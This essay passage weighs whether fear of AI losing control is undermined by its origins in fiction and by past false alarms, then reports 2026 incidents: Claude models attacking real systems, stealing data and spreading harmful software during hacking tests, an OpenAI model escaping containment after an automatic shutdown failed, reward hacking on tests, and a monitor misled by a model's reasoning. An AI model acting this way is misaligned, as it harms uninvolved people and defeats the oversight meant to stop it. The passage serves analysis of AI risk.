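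Boudry thinks philosophers use the label too freely. At a séance with a Ouija board, people rest their hands on a glass, which slides from letter to letter and spells out messages. The participants insist they aren't pushing it, but psychologists have found that they are, through tiny muscle movements they don't notice. This doesn't strictly prove that no ghost is involved, but the moving glass was the only reason to believe in one, and the muscle movements explain it better.

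A good origin can also support a belief. The blog post *The Genetic Fallacy* points out that we trust a move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue because we understand how its program searches, even though we can't check the search ourselves. If we can trust the computer for that reason, we should also be able to distrust a belief that came from a bad method.

Kahane breaks a debunking argument into two premises. The first is that a particular cause explains the belief, and the second is that this cause is "off track", meaning that it doesn't lead people towards the truth. Both are harder to establish than they look. Every belief has some irrelevant causes. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but this is no objection to relativity. Debunking a belief requires showing that the off-track cause explains it so completely that good reasons played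 no part.

How should you react on discovering that one of your beliefs may have a bad origin? Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, imagines an experiment in which you watch a short video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill old people. The data convince you, and you buy your grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then write to say that hidden images in the video made half the participants interpret the data in a particular way, but they can't tell you which half you were in.

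You can't argue that pets obviously help and so you must have been in the half that wasn't misled, because that assumes what is in doubt. Vavova's rule is to set aside the belief and your arguments for it, then ask whether you have good reason to think you are mistaken. Here you do, since there is a 50% chance that the images misled you, so you should become less confident. The mere possibility of a hidden influence wouldn't be a good enough reason.

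Films and novels shaped many people's impressions of robots in the British and Japanese survey, and they might be an influence of this kind on people who fear AI. Someone who feels that intelligent machines are sinister but can't say why should trust that feeling less after learning this.

But Vavova adds that people can't correct for an influence without knowing which way it has pushed them. Fiction may have made people too afraid of AI, or made the danger seem too silly to consider. Andreessen begins by assuring readers that AI is not killer robots "like you see in the movies". A reader who accepts this may also dismiss Wiener's war game, which doesn't involve a robot with a will of its own.

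### Does insensitivity make a fear worthless?

The first step of the debunking argument overstates the evidence, because public worry responds to some new machines, though only loosely, and some experts have changed their minds as machines improved. Even if the first step were true, it wouldn't follow that the fear has nothing to do with danger.

Philosophers call a belief "sensitive" when the person would not hold it if it were false. Many debunking arguments assume that an insensitive belief is unjustified. Thurow (2018), in *Debunking and fully apt belief*, describes a problem with this assumption. A drunk man who is bad at darts throws one over his shoulder with his back to the board, believing he will miss. He would believe this even if the dart were about to hit the bullseye, so his belief is insensitive, but it is still reasonable.

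Conditional warnings about future machines, such as Good's in 1965, are often similarly insensitive to what current machines can do. If Good was wrong about ultraintelligent machines, he couldn't have learned it from any computer of the time. A warning about what machines will do once they reach a certain level of ability shouldn't get stronger or weaker with every new model below that level.

This comparison only partly helps Good. The man with the dart has reason for his belief because he has seen many bad throws, but nobody had ever seen an ultraintelligent machine. Good's conclusion therefore depends entirely on his argument about what such a machine could do.

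### Do experts and the public fear for the same reasons?

If expert warnings are just the public fear in technical language, whatever discredits the fear also discredits the warnings. Some evidence suggests that the two share a source. Turing mentioned Butler's *Erewhon* when he described machines taking control, and Wiener explained his worries with *The Monkey's Paw* and the sorcerer's apprentice.

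But a story can draw someone's attention to a problem without being their reason for believing in it. Kahane gives the example of a theory about why Karl Marx wrote about alienation, the sense of being cut off from one's own work and nature. The theory is that he did so because he had a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if this is true, the disease may only have led Marx to the subject, and he may then have found good reasons for his views.

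Wiener's case is easier to check because his opinion changed. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a page of his unpublished 1949 essay that already uses *The Monkey's Paw*. He became much more worried only after Samuel's program had learned to play draughts. The program can explain why his worry grew, but the story can't, because he already knew it.

Thurow reaches a similar conclusion about religion. He thinks psychologists' theories could debunk religious belief if people held it only because of the mental processes those theories describe. But most believers also rely on arguments, so he concludes that their beliefs are not debunked.

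Boudry would object that people often invent arguments for what they already believe. He suspects that the traditional proofs of God's existence began this way. Someone frightened by a film at ten could likewise collect technical reasons to fear AI in his forties. His sincerity would not be evidence that his reasons were good, and he might not look very hard for objections.

However, this affects how much we should trust him more than whether his arguments work. Readers can check the arguments without having seen the film. Wiener's war game shows how a machine could follow its instructions and still cause a disaster, whatever his motive for thinking of it.

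Shared causes matter more when people count experts instead of reading their arguments. Take the invented estimate of 10% again, and suppose an expert is twice as likely to give a warning if the danger is real than if it isn't. One warning raises the estimate to 18.2%. Warnings from two experts who reached their views independently would raise it to 30.8%, because the odds double twice, from 1:9 to 4:9. If the second expert is only repeating what the first one told her, the estimate should stay at 18.2%.

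So the hundreds of signatures on the 2023 extinction statement are weaker evidence than hundreds of separate judgements would be, but stronger evidence than a single judgement if some of the signatories had worked through the arguments for themselves.

Experts who are not worried may also have copied one another. Vavova discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford's students tended to accept a distinction between kinds of truth and Harvard's tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed him, because going to Oxford was no reason to think the distinction was sound. An AI researcher whose colleagues all dismiss the idea of losing control has as much reason to be disturbed as one whose colleagues all fear it.

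### A constant cause

One reply to the debunking argument is that a constant fear might have a constant and real cause, as it does for people who live on a volcano. One possible cause is the difficulty of telling any powerful automatic system exactly what one wants, which is the central problem in Wiener's 1960 paper. Making the machine faster or cleverer doesn't remove this problem, so thoughtful people could have noticed it in every decade.

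On this view, people have the belief because it is true. Klement shows that such reasoning can be reasonable. Writing in 2002, he imagined being sure that the 2004 Olympics would be in Athens without remembering how he knew. The best explanation was that he had learned it from a newspaper or another reliable source, so he could trust his belief. But he points out that such an argument fails if somebody finds a better explanation for the belief.

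Another possible explanation for the fear of machines draws on a theory from the psychology of religion, described by Boudry, that human brains evolved to notice other agents too readily. It was safer for our ancestors to mistake the wind in the leaves for an enemy than to miss a real enemy, who could kill them. The theory's supporters use it to explain belief in gods. It could also explain why people suspect that a machine has wishes of its own, especially one that talks.

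The two explanations predict different fears. If people see agents everywhere, they would mostly fear machines that hate them or want power. If they have noticed how hard it is to state an aim, they would fear machines that obey too literally. Čapek's robots and the newspapers' "monster in control" fit the first prediction, while Wiener's bottle factory and Russell's objection to fixed objectives fit the second. The constant-cause reply is therefore a fairly good defense of one line of expert warnings, but a much weaker defense of the popular fear of a robot revolt.

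Some of the folklore may still contain a real lesson. Stories about wishes that come true in the wrong way are much older than computers, and people may have kept telling them partly because everyone had carelessly asked for something and regretted getting it. If so, the fact that a fear comes from old stories doesn't show that it is mistaken.

Andreessen comes close to conceding this. He supposes that myths about dangerous technology evolved to make people take the risks of new inventions seriously, and he notes that fire can burn down cities. He complains that the myths ignore the much greater benefits and stir up emotion. But if they work as he describes, they are a crude alarm for real dangers, and the second step of the debunking argument is wrong. However, an alarm that goes off for nearly every invention has a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1, as in the second row of the table.

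The constant-cause reply can explain why people keep noticing a problem, but not how serious the problem is at any given time. A fear that has been the same since 1950 can't show whether AI is dangerous this year, because that depends on what the machines can do and what people let them control.

### Constant reassurance

People have called computers harmless for as long as others have called them dangerous. The War Department played down ENIAC's abilities in February 1946. In 1960, after Wiener's warning, a newspaper reported that IBM experts saw no threat of electronic brains taking over man's world (Freethink reproduces the clipping). In 2023, Andreessen promised that AI was "controlled by people, like any other technology".

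The same debunking argument could be made against reassurance. If reassurance appears whatever machines can do, then its cause is unrelated to how safe they are, and it is no evidence of safety. The last step would be to conclude that the current calm is unfounded and we should all be afraid. Hardly anyone would accept this argument, and its last step fails for the same reason as in the argument against fear. Kahane notes that the beliefs on both sides of a dispute may have debunking explanations.

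People often give reassurance because it suits them. In *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, Worsnip discusses a billionaire who studies the arguments and sincerely concludes that income tax is theft. He may be right, and his arguments may be clever, but the conclusion fits his interests so neatly that they probably affected his reasoning. Worsnip thinks that people who notice this about their own beliefs should usually become less confident in them.

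IBM's experts were in a similar position, and so is Andreessen, since AI is central to many of the start-ups he invests in (Fortune, 2023). In his critical notes on Andreessen's essay, Alan Jacobs noticed that Andreessen's description of AI also changes to suit his argument. Andreessen calls AI infinitely patient and compassionate when he is praising it, but says it is only code and doesn't want anything when he is dismissing the danger.

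Andreessen uses the same kind of argument against people who warn about AI. He compares them to the two groups that supported the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. "Baptists" sincerely believed that drink was ruining society, and "bootleggers" made money by selling it illegally. He counts as bootleggers both company heads who hope that regulation will keep out competitors and AI safety researchers, because people pay them to worry. He has a point, since a salary can bias a pessimist as easily as an investment can bias an optimist. But he also says that questioning people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments need an answer.

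The odds form shows how much an interested party's statement should change an estimate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a computer company would call its machines harmless with probability 0.99 if they were and 0.97 if they weren't. Its reassurance would lower an estimate of the danger only from 10% to 9.8%. On these numbers, the probability that the company would instead warn that people might lose control of its machines is 0.03 if the danger is real and 0.01 if it isn't, so a warning would raise the estimate from 10% to 25%.

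A warning from an AI company today is probably weaker evidence of danger than one from IBM in the 1950s. IBM risked losing customers by frightening them and had nothing obvious to gain, while a company that calls its AI dangerously powerful is also advertising how powerful it is.

None of this shows which side is more biased. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that when someone says people worry too much, others can reply that people also ignore problems that would be scary to think about or expensive to fix. Both tendencies are real, but to find out which has distorted opinion about AI more, we would need to know how dangerous AI is, which was the original question.

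## Do past false alarms show that today's concern is mistaken?

Past false alarms can't show that today's concern is mistaken, though they are a good reason to distrust exact dates and vivid stories about how a disaster will unfold. The strength of the argument from past false alarms depends on which earlier warnings people count and how they decide that a warning failed.

### A century of failed predictions

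Landau-Taylor gives the most careful version of the argument in his Palladium essay. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Since the First World War, the Western public has nearly always expected some technology to destroy civilisation, and civilisation is still here.
2. Such predictions have a huge audience, so they spread even when the reasoning behind them has gaps. Landau-Taylor writes that demand for technological apocalypses "is much greater than the supply".
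3. The gap is usually in the same place. Writers show that a disaster is possible in principle, then treat it as something that will happen soon.
4. Predictions of AI doom have the same audience and the same gap.
5. So people should not believe them until somebody supplies a complete argument.

In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard popularised the idea of a "cobalt bomb", a nuclear weapon designed to spread fallout that stays deadly for years. Covering the whole Earth with such fallout would kill everyone outside a shelter. But weather spreads fallout very unevenly, and nobody ever built a cobalt bomb. In 1968 the zoologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* that overpopulation would bring mass starvation in the 1970s. The population did grow, but food is now far more abundant than it was then.

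Landau-Taylor finds the same leap in forecasts about AI. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a long analysis of when AI might transform the world, and admitted assuming a "relatively unrealistic path" because it was simpler to analyse. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, needed an added note saying that 2027 was only the single most likely year and that the middle estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. Landau-Taylor thinks that without the graphs and simplifying assumptions, little remains except a feeling among well-informed people that AI will transform the world soon.

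This is a much better argument than a bare list of past mistakes, because readers can look for the missing step themselves. But the gap Landau-Taylor finds is mostly about timing. He says himself that people who warn about AI mainly add the claim that powerful machines are coming soon, since the idea that such machines would be dangerous is old and common. His criticism of the forecasts therefore doesn't apply to Wiener's war game, because Wiener gave no date. Landau-Taylor's remark that the technology of 2026 "does not seem especially close" to destroying civilisation is also an impression about timing.

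### Coffee, printing and panic

Others make the argument much more briefly. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to lead AI research at Meta, has compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee, according to the blogger algon33. In a 2026 keynote at the United Nations, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he drew an analogy with the printing press and spoke of "medieval obscurantism". Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reports that he calls fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive", partly because they are depressing some high school students. His concern about students is itself a warning that something new is harming the young, and such warnings are common on lists of false alarms.

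In a 2023 essay, Andreessen compares worry about AI to a "moral panic". An article in INSEAD Knowledge says that people once spread frightening stories about electricity and television, and that the AI bogeyman "hasn't yet come to get us". City AM's *Fears of evil innovations are as wrong as they’ve always been* makes the bluntest claim, that the fear of widespread hardship from new technology "has never once proved correct".

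None of these comparisons is specific to losing control. Coffee can't pursue an aim, and a printing press can't run without an operator. The comparisons could still matter as evidence that people always overestimate the danger of new things, but testing that claim also means counting the dangers people underestimated.

### Counting the dangers people ignored

Scott Alexander replies on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that people worried too little about tobacco, which killed a great many of them, and about lead in petrol, which poisoned children. If someone lists ten false alarms, an opponent can list ten neglected dangers. Neither list shows which kind is more common, because examples chosen to support a conclusion show only that at least that many exist.

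Alexander admits that people on his own side argue the same way. Stuart Russell often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander liked this example, but one mistaken sceptic proves as little about AI as one mistaken worrier. He says that anyone who uses either pattern as evidence would have to show that it is the more common one, and he doubts that anyone has.

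Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, come closest to such a count. They collected 88 health and environmental cases that critics had described as over-regulation of a harmless or minor risk, and checked each one against scientific reviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the warning and scientists later became highly confident that the suspected risk didn't exist. Only four cases met both conditions. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in roughly another third scientists still didn't know.

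So lists of famous false alarms are not very reliable. But four out of 88 makes false alarms look rarer than they are, because the study excluded warnings that no government acted on. These include the claims that coffee causes pancreatic cancer and that a common childhood vaccine causes autism, which most people would call false alarms. Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are few compared with neglected dangers, but the 88 cases can't show this because they aren't a random sample of all warnings.

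A risk can also be real but much smaller than people feared. Hansen and Tickner count acid rain as real because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States, although a 1996 assessment found no known harm to most forests. Their study therefore refutes the claim that such fears have never proved correct, but it barely weakens Landau-Taylor's version, because he accepts that many of the problems were real and objects to people describing them as the end of the world.

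### Who decides that a warning failed?

*The Doomers Were Right* (2025), the post by algon33, argues that warnings people like to mock came true: that coffee houses would breed revolution, that machines would put textile workers out of work and that books would weaken people's memories. Alexander agrees about coffee houses, since people who met in them helped to organise revolutions in England and France.

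Both lists include the textile workers. City AM counts the Luddites' fear as mistaken because Britain grew rich after their revolts, while the post counts it as correct because the machines did replace the workers. Both descriptions can be true, since growth in national income by 1850 did little for a weaver who lost his living in 1815. The two writers disagree about whose losses matter and how long to wait before judging.

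The post's case has limits, which its author mostly admits. Many of the warnings were vague and exaggerated. For example, a warning that coffee houses would destroy society was wrong even if they did produce some rebels. The changes also brought benefits that the author thinks outweighed the harm. The post gives no evidence for some of its verdicts, such as the claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works.

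This disagreement matters for a gradual loss of control, but not for extinction, which would leave nobody to approve of the outcome. Suppose people over time let machines make most of their decisions, as Weizenbaum feared, and their grandchildren see nothing wrong with it. Historians might then list Weizenbaum's book among the false alarms, although what he warned about had happened.

### Warnings that nobody has tested yet

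Good's warning was conditional on people building ultraintelligent machines. Years of safe experience with less capable machines therefore hardly test it.

The comparison also partly supports the sceptics. If motorcycles and then small cars cross safely, the notice becomes harder to believe. Similarly, each more capable generation of machines that people keep under control is some evidence that they can control the next. That evidence is weaker if, as Bostrom argues, a machine would behave well only until it was strong enough to resist.

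A conditional warning can also become an excuse. Andreessen complains that people who warn about AI don't answer simple questions: "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asks how anyone would know that the danger was near. These questions are fair, because people who never say what machines must be able to do before the harm follows can keep postponing the disaster forever.

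Some warnings pass Andreessen's test, at least in part. Good said what kind of machine he meant and thought it would probably exist before 2001. He was wrong about the date, which should count against confident forecasts of when such machines will arrive, but not against his claim about what would happen afterwards. The 2023 statement on extinction, by contrast, includes neither a condition nor a date, so it is hard to imagine an observation that would refute it. None of this shows whether any machine now meets the conditions in the older warnings.

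### Disasters that people prevented

A warning can fail to come true because people listened to it. Landau-Taylor's list contains likely examples, such as the 1972 prediction in *The Limits to Growth* that pollution would make the world uninhabitable. He replies that "the normal operation of industry" solved the problem, and that city smog and acid rain have largely gone. But he also says that most wealthy countries made companies install the necessary equipment during the 1970s. Companies that act because a law requires it are not simply operating as normal, and governments rarely pass such laws until people complain.

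He can still reply that the world was never close to becoming uninhabitable, since cleaning up was affordable and didn't require a change of civilisation. To tell a prevented disaster from an imaginary one, we need to know what would have happened without the precautions. People have argued about this for more than 25 years with the millennium bug, or Y2K.

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers could not tell 2000 from 1900. In 2000, a program that calculated age by subtracting 65 from 00 would give minus 65 for someone born in 1965. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recalls that by the late 1990s newspapers were warning of power cuts, failing water supplies and bank records that would vanish overnight. Governments and companies spent about US$300 billion on repairs, according to The Conversation, though Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K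 scare*, puts the figure as high as US$500 billion. Very little happened on 1 January 2000.

John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had been sceptical before the date, argues that most of the money was wasted. His best evidence comes from people who didn't prepare:

- **Italy** set up an official body that first met in February 1999 and limited its repairs to critical systems. A British business group advised people not to travel there.
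- **Eastern Europe** did almost nothing, and some Western governments planned to evacuate their diplomats.
- **Small American businesses** numbered more than 23 million, and surveys had found many of them unready.

All three had few reported problems. Quiggin also argues that people could have predicted this. The consultancy Gartner expected 35% of the failures to happen during 1999, when computers began to process dates in the following year, and the rest, about twice as many, in 2000. Since nobody had reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. This argument is clever but a little hasty, because many organisations had already repaired their critical systems, so the lack of reported failures in 1999 was partly a result of those repairs.

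Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who worked on the problem, insists that the danger was real. He writes in the Gulf Times that the work prevented tens of thousands of failures, and describes one that it missed. A medical screening system that had worked perfectly for ten years began to calculate risks incorrectly in January 2000, and women at high risk were wrongly told that they needed no further tests.

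Defenders of the Y2K repairs give two explanations for why those who prepared little also had little trouble. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) says that poorer countries depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. The Conversation adds that software companies distributed corrections worldwide, which protected customers who had done nothing themselves. Quiggin answers that Italy had plenty of computers, and that if countries could rely on other people's corrections, Australia should have done so too. But somebody had to write those corrections, so not everyone could have waited for them.

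In surveys before 2000, more than 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K faults, and the public had noticed almost none of them. This supports both Thomas's view that the bug was common and Quiggin's view that most organisations could repair the damage quickly. The warning of faults was correct, but the warning of general collapse was probably wrong and would have been wrong even with less preparation, because the places that prepared least didn't collapse.

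Some people treat Y2K as a model for AI. The blog post *Y2K*, by someone who works on programming tools, presents the response to Y2K as a success that AI safety researchers should learn from. The comparison has a serious weakness. As the arguments over Italy show, people can judge the Y2K repairs only because some countries made few of them. If advanced AI could escape control everywhere at once, there would be no unprepared country to compare with the rest.

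Quiggin thought that most organisations should have dealt with Y2K by waiting for faults to appear and then fixing them, though he made an exception for a few critical systems. Waiting works when a fault is small, visible and reversible, but in Wiener's war game the first serious fault is a nuclear war. So even people who agree with Quiggin about Y2K need a further argument to apply his advice to machines that could do great harm before anyone corrected them.

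Quiggin also differs from Landau-Taylor in attributing the overspending to managers' incentives rather than to people's desire for tales of doom. Managers who advised waiting risked blame, and perhaps a lawsuit, if anything failed, while nobody punished managers for spending too much. An AI company's incentives are less one-sided, because a company that delays a product to make it safer may lose customers to a rival.

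### A record that only survivors can keep

If a past warning of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to count it, so any list of past warnings must consist entirely of ones that did not come true. Survivors would see the same perfect record of false alarms whether the world had been safe or lucky.

If 1,000 planets each had a 1% chance of extinction a year and another 1,000 had a 0.01% chance, about 471 of the first group and 993 of the second would still have inhabitants after 75 years. On all of these surviving planets, every past prediction of extinction would have failed. A survivor picked at random would have a 32% chance (471 out of 1,464) of coming from the riskier group, down from 50% at the start. So 75 years of survival is some evidence of safety, but not nearly as much as the unbroken record suggests. Philosophers disagree about whether the inhabitants themselves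 can draw even this much from their survival, since they could not have observed their own extinction.

This point applies only to disasters that leave no witnesses, so it is easy to overuse. A machine that killed a million people would be in the history books, as would a city that lost control of its water supply for a year, so the absence of such events is ordinary evidence. Alexander notes that predictions of mass death have sometimes come true, so records can contain very bad outcomes.

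Survivorship bias also matters less for computers than for nuclear weapons. Humanity may have needed luck to avoid a nuclear war between 1951 and 2000, but it didn't need luck to survive a computer escaping control, because the computers of the time could not have caused human extinction.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple formula for estimating the chance of an event from past experience:

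chance next time = (times it has happened + 1) / (number of trials + 2)

The added numbers come from assuming that, before the first trial, every value of the chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. They keep the estimated chance above zero even if the event hasn't happened yet.

Suppose we treat each year since Turing's talk in 1951 as a trial that could have produced a catastrophic loss of control to machines. There have been 75 trials and no such catastrophe, so the chance of one next year is 1/77, or about 1.3%. To find the chance within ten years, we first work out the chance that all ten pass without a catastrophe. For the first year, that chance is 76/77. If that year passes without one, there have been 76 such years, so the chance for the second is 77/78, and so on up to 85/86 for the tenth. Multiplying these fractions and cancelling gives 76/86, or about 88%. The chance of at least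 one catastrophe in ten years is therefore about 12%.

But someone who thinks earlier machines couldn't have escaped control may count only the last three years, and the same formula then gives 1/5 for next year. A third person may count predictions instead of years. Landau-Taylor describes about eight popular predictions of technological apocalypse before AI, covering the weapons feared between the world wars, atomic explosions, worldwide fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming.

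| What counts as a trial | Trials without a catastrophe | Chance at the next trial | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year since 1951 | 75 | 1/77, or 1.3% | 12% |
| Each of the last three years | 3 | 1/5, or 20% | 71% |
| Each popular prediction of technological apocalypse | 8 | 1/10, or 10% | Not defined |

None of these figures is an estimate of the risk from AI. With only three trials, the result depends mostly on Laplace's starting assumption, which gives a chance of 1/2 before any trials. That is not a reasonable estimate of the chance that an untried technology will cause a catastrophe in its first year. The formula also treats all trials alike, as if the computers of 1951 had been as likely to escape control as the AI agents of 2026.

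The answer depends on the choice of reference class. The chance for next year is about 15 times as high in the second row as in the first, although both people agree about every event since 1951. They disagree about which years tested the warning, and the formula can't be used to determine that. They could also disagree about what counts as an event. Someone who counted the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would get 2/5 from the last three years instead of 1/5.

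Past cases can mislead people into fear as easily as into calm. Hansen and Tickner describe a case from January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza and one died. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. Because there had been epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968, some scientists also thought another was due around 1977. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people received the vaccine before the programme ended, and some of them died as a result of it.

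### What the failures do teach

Past forecasts give good reason to be wary of predicted dates. Ehrlich expected famine in the 1970s, Good first guessed 1978 for the ultraintelligent machine, and Simon predicted a computer chess champion about 30 years too early. All three knew their subjects, so expertise evidently doesn't make someone good at predicting when things will happen. Confident claims that a technology is still decades away deserve the same caution, as Rutherford's mistake shows.

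The record is also a reason to be careful with vivid scenarios. Every detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to be exactly right. People losing control of some AI system by 2040 is more likely than a swarm of agents taking over the internet in the summer of 2027, because the first could happen in many more ways. If the summer of 2027 passes without such a takeover, that prediction will have been wrong, but the general worry should weaken only slightly.

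Landau-Taylor's demand for a complete argument is the most useful part of his case. For AI, that argument would have to show that sufficiently capable machines can exist, that someone will build them within a stated time, that they would escape control unless people took special care, and that the care people take would not be enough. Suppose someone gives these steps illustrative probabilities of 90%, 50%, 30% and 50%, each assuming the earlier steps are true. The probability that all four are true is then about 7%. Someone who considered only the 90% would be far too worried, making the leap from "possible" to "soon" that Landau-Taylor describes.

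Multiplying the probabilities of each step can understate the risk, because it leaves out other routes to the same outcome. For example, people could lose control by handing over their decisions to machines that never try to escape. And 7% is not a small probability for an event that might be permanent; most people would refuse to board an aircraft with that chance of crashing.

Landau-Taylor himself accepts that technology's power to destroy keeps growing, and writes that "surely we are closer today than in 1918". If he is right, past false alarms become a poorer guide, because they happened when technology could do less.

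## How do the old warnings and replies fare against today's machines?

The early warnings have held up better than the early reassurances. AI systems sometimes carry out tasks in ways their owners clearly did not want, and people may not notice until hours or months later. The systems also now outperform experts at some intellectual work. But every machine known to have escaped human control either stopped on its own or did not prevent people from stopping it, and the damage has been small compared with what Wiener described.

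This is how the main claims of 1951 to 1960 stood in December 2026:

| Claim | Who made it | State |
|---|---|---|
| Learning machines find strategies their makers did not foresee | Turing and Wiener | Met |
| A machine pursues its task in ways people did not want | Wiener | Met, with limited harm |
| People find out too late to step in | Wiener | Partly met |
| Machines think better than people | Turing | Partly met, in some fields |
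| Machines sharpen their wits by talking to one another | Turing | Partly met: they talk, but nobody has shown that it makes them cleverer |
| A badly stated aim costs a country everything it values | Wiener | Unmet |
| Machines take control | Turing | Unmet |
| Machines defy people because they have wishes of their own | Wiener suggested it, Samuel denied it | Unmet, on the evidence so far |

A warning doesn't become true because one of its conditions is met. Machines that think better than people might still do as people wish.

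### The task at any cost

Anthropic tests whether its models can break into computers by giving them a practice target and telling them to retrieve a secret from it. In four of these exercises, the instructions said the model had no internet access, but it was online because an outside partner had set up the exercise wrongly. According to Anthropic's alignment assessment of September 2026, four Claude models attacked real systems unrelated to the exercise in seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

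In one case, a real company shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise anyway. It downloaded users' data and deleted records. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then entered a security company's database.

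These incidents resemble Wiener's war game. The instructions stated the goal but did not specify which systems were off limits, just as the officers' rules did not mention cities. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

It helped less with Mythos 5. Researchers restarted that exercise from various points and edited what the model saw to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

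Wiener's explanation therefore covers only part of what went wrong. His machine does harm because nobody has told it what people care about. Claude learned plenty about that in training and can often identify what would be wrong. An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, described price-fixing as unethical but found excuses for doing it in a business test. Stating the purpose more carefully, which was Wiener's main advice, won't fix a machine that can describe the right purpose but acts on another.

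A machine can acquire the wrong purpose through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. If the task is to repair faulty software and the score is the number of checks the software then passes, a model can earn full marks by repairing the software or by tampering with the checks. Researchers call such tampering reward hacking, and it is a small-scale example of what Wiener called a "nominal victory on points".

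Reward hacking is now a routine problem for AI companies. OpenAI named it as one of four patterns behind the Hugging Face break-in, along with persistence at tasks that seemed impossible. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) mentions another OpenAI model that publicly exposed a researcher's access key while trying to cheat at proving a theorem. Anthropic says the problem gets harder to reduce as models advance. But it isn't clear that reward hacking caused Anthropic's own incidents. The company found no single cause for Mythos 5's slanted reasoning, which did not become more common during training.

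Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies describing their own products, so they could be playing the incidents down. Anthropic did so at first, when it said in July that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September because the models had explained away considerable evidence that the systems were real. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system.

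Faulty test set-ups can't explain every case either. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a similar break-in by a Meta model, which Meta also blamed on an outside tester's mistake. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported an incident in August in which testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model still took a series of actions that nobody had authorised.

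### Finding out too late

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model got out of a training environment that was supposed to keep it offline, and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to TechSpot, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

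People could still stop the model, so this was not a full loss of control. It was a "deviation", the mildest grade on the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed. But it shows why Wiener doubted that an off switch was enough. The switch that was supposed to work at machine speed failed, and a second switch worked only because a person realised that the first had failed.

OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. It also abandoned the model that had escaped and planned to train a new one from scratch. This was its second slowdown in two months. In August, Heath (2026) had reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety after an earlier escape.

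OpenAI described its new precautions in November. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now takes place without live internet access. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The output also stops if the central system breaks down. Wiener thought such failsafe devices were useful against dangers that engineers already understood, and OpenAI has understood this danger since September.

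The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to stop the model. In the September incident, someone could have made that decision about 18 minutes after the escape, so with the new system the model would have run for about 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours. Almost all of that time would have been spent noticing the problem.

A company can take far longer than that to notice an incident. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August, whereas the owner of Wiener's bottle factory learned of his mistake after only six months. Outsiders may also have to wait to hear of an incident. An OpenAI agent got around the restrictions on an Australian government statistics site in June, and the authorities did not hear of it until September.

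Speed explains little of Anthropic's delay. Wiener expected machines to act too fast for people to follow, but each of these runs took 10 hours or more, so a person watching would have had time to intervene. Nobody was watching, because there are too many runs to watch. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed the January incident. The company later searched 481 million records for other incidents and found none as serious. One person spending a minute on each record and working 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to read them all.

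Anthropic therefore used a first scan to select 9.2 million records and Claude to review them. Using one AI to supervise another creates a problem that Wiener didn't discuss, because the supervisor can be persuaded that bad behaviour is acceptable. When Anthropic tested its current monitors on the old incidents, those that block actions in progress reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning convinced it that the systems were only simulated.

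By August, US lawmakers were stepping up their efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, which would make an off switch compulsory. Such a law would help in a case like OpenAI's, where people knew about the problem and the shutdown failed. It would not have helped in the January incident, because nobody knew there was anything to switch off.

### Outstripping the makers

Turing said that once machine thinking had started, it would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". It now has in parts of mathematics, where AI systems in 2026 proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

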